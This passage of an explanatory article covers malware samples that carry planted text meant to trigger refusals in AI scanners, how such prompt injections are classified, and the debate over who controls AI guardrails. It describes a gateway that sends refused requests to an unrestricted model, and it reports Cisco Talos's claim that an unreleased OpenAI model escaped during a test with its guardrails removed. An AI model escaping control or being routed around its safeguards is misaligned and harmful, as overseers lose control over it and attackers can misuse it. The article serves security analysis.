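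*ATLAS* also classifies Skynet's text as a direct prompt injection. But Choi and colleagues classify text in a malware sample as indirect, which matches the term's original meaning. Searching the catalogue only for indirect injections would therefore miss Skynet.

### Who should control the guardrails

Planted text that triggers a refusal exploits a restriction that the AI provider chose. Cisco Talos argues that security teams should choose the restrictions themselves. It calls the time they lose to refusals a "safety penalty", which attackers avoid by using models with fewer restrictions. In its newsletter, Cisco Talos proposes keeping guardrails but letting each organisation adapt them to its own threats and temporarily lift particular safeguards with authorisation.

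Cisco Talos describes several ways to gain this control. An organisation can run a model on its own hardware, which is expensive and requires specialists, or rent computing capacity from a company that adds no refusals of its own. Organisations in the same industry could also share a model, if they could agree on its rules. The option closest to the advice on escalation is a gateway that detects refusals from the main model and forwards those requests to a smaller, unrestricted one. But the two models may interpret the same request differently, and a cover story can still mislead a model without guardrails.

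Providers keep restrictions because attackers can use the same abilities. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) says that progress in this field can strengthen security but also create new risks. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) adds that broader access requires more confidence about who is using a model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* considers the risk that someone could divert advanced capabilities or force an approved organisation to share its access.

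Sophos discovered a criminal test lab whose operators used Claude and described their work as a "red team" project. This case supports the providers' caution about lifting restrictions, because a user's own description is a poor basis for doing so. The existing restrictions did not stop the operators.

Cisco Talos's main example supports both sides of the argument over guardrails. A refusal delayed Hugging Face's investigation of a breach, but Cisco Talos says the breach came from an unreleased OpenAI model that escaped during a test in which its developers had removed its guardrails.

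Both providers now relax some safeguards for defenders they have vetted. OpenAI's programme reduces refusals for tasks such as malware analysis but still blocks requests for help stealing credentials or deploying malware. It requires phishing-resistant account protection. Anthropic's programme has three tiers. The lowest, Defense Access, covers malware analysis and is open to both individuals and organisations. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for this tier within two days. It verifies applicants' identities and normally requires them to let it retain data to monitor for misuse.

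These programmes leave the final decision with the provider. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access, and warns that approved users may still encounter refusals. Fable was not on its list of models for the programme before or after an October 2026 update. If the relaxed account in Cisco Talos's evaluation belonged to this programme, that may explain why Fable's safeguards blocked most attempts.

By default, Anthropic's approval covers only an organisation's own security work. A company that sells malware scanners needs separate approval to use the model in them, which is available only if customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. A product that displayed the model's explanations word for word would probably not qualify.

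Trusted access may also fail to stop the trick used in Hades and GuardBreaker. Both programmes relax restrictions on cybersecurity work, but the planted texts are about nuclear or biological weapons, and neither provider says that approved defenders face fewer blocks on those subjects. A scanner with trusted access could therefore still receive a refusal and need another way to examine the file.
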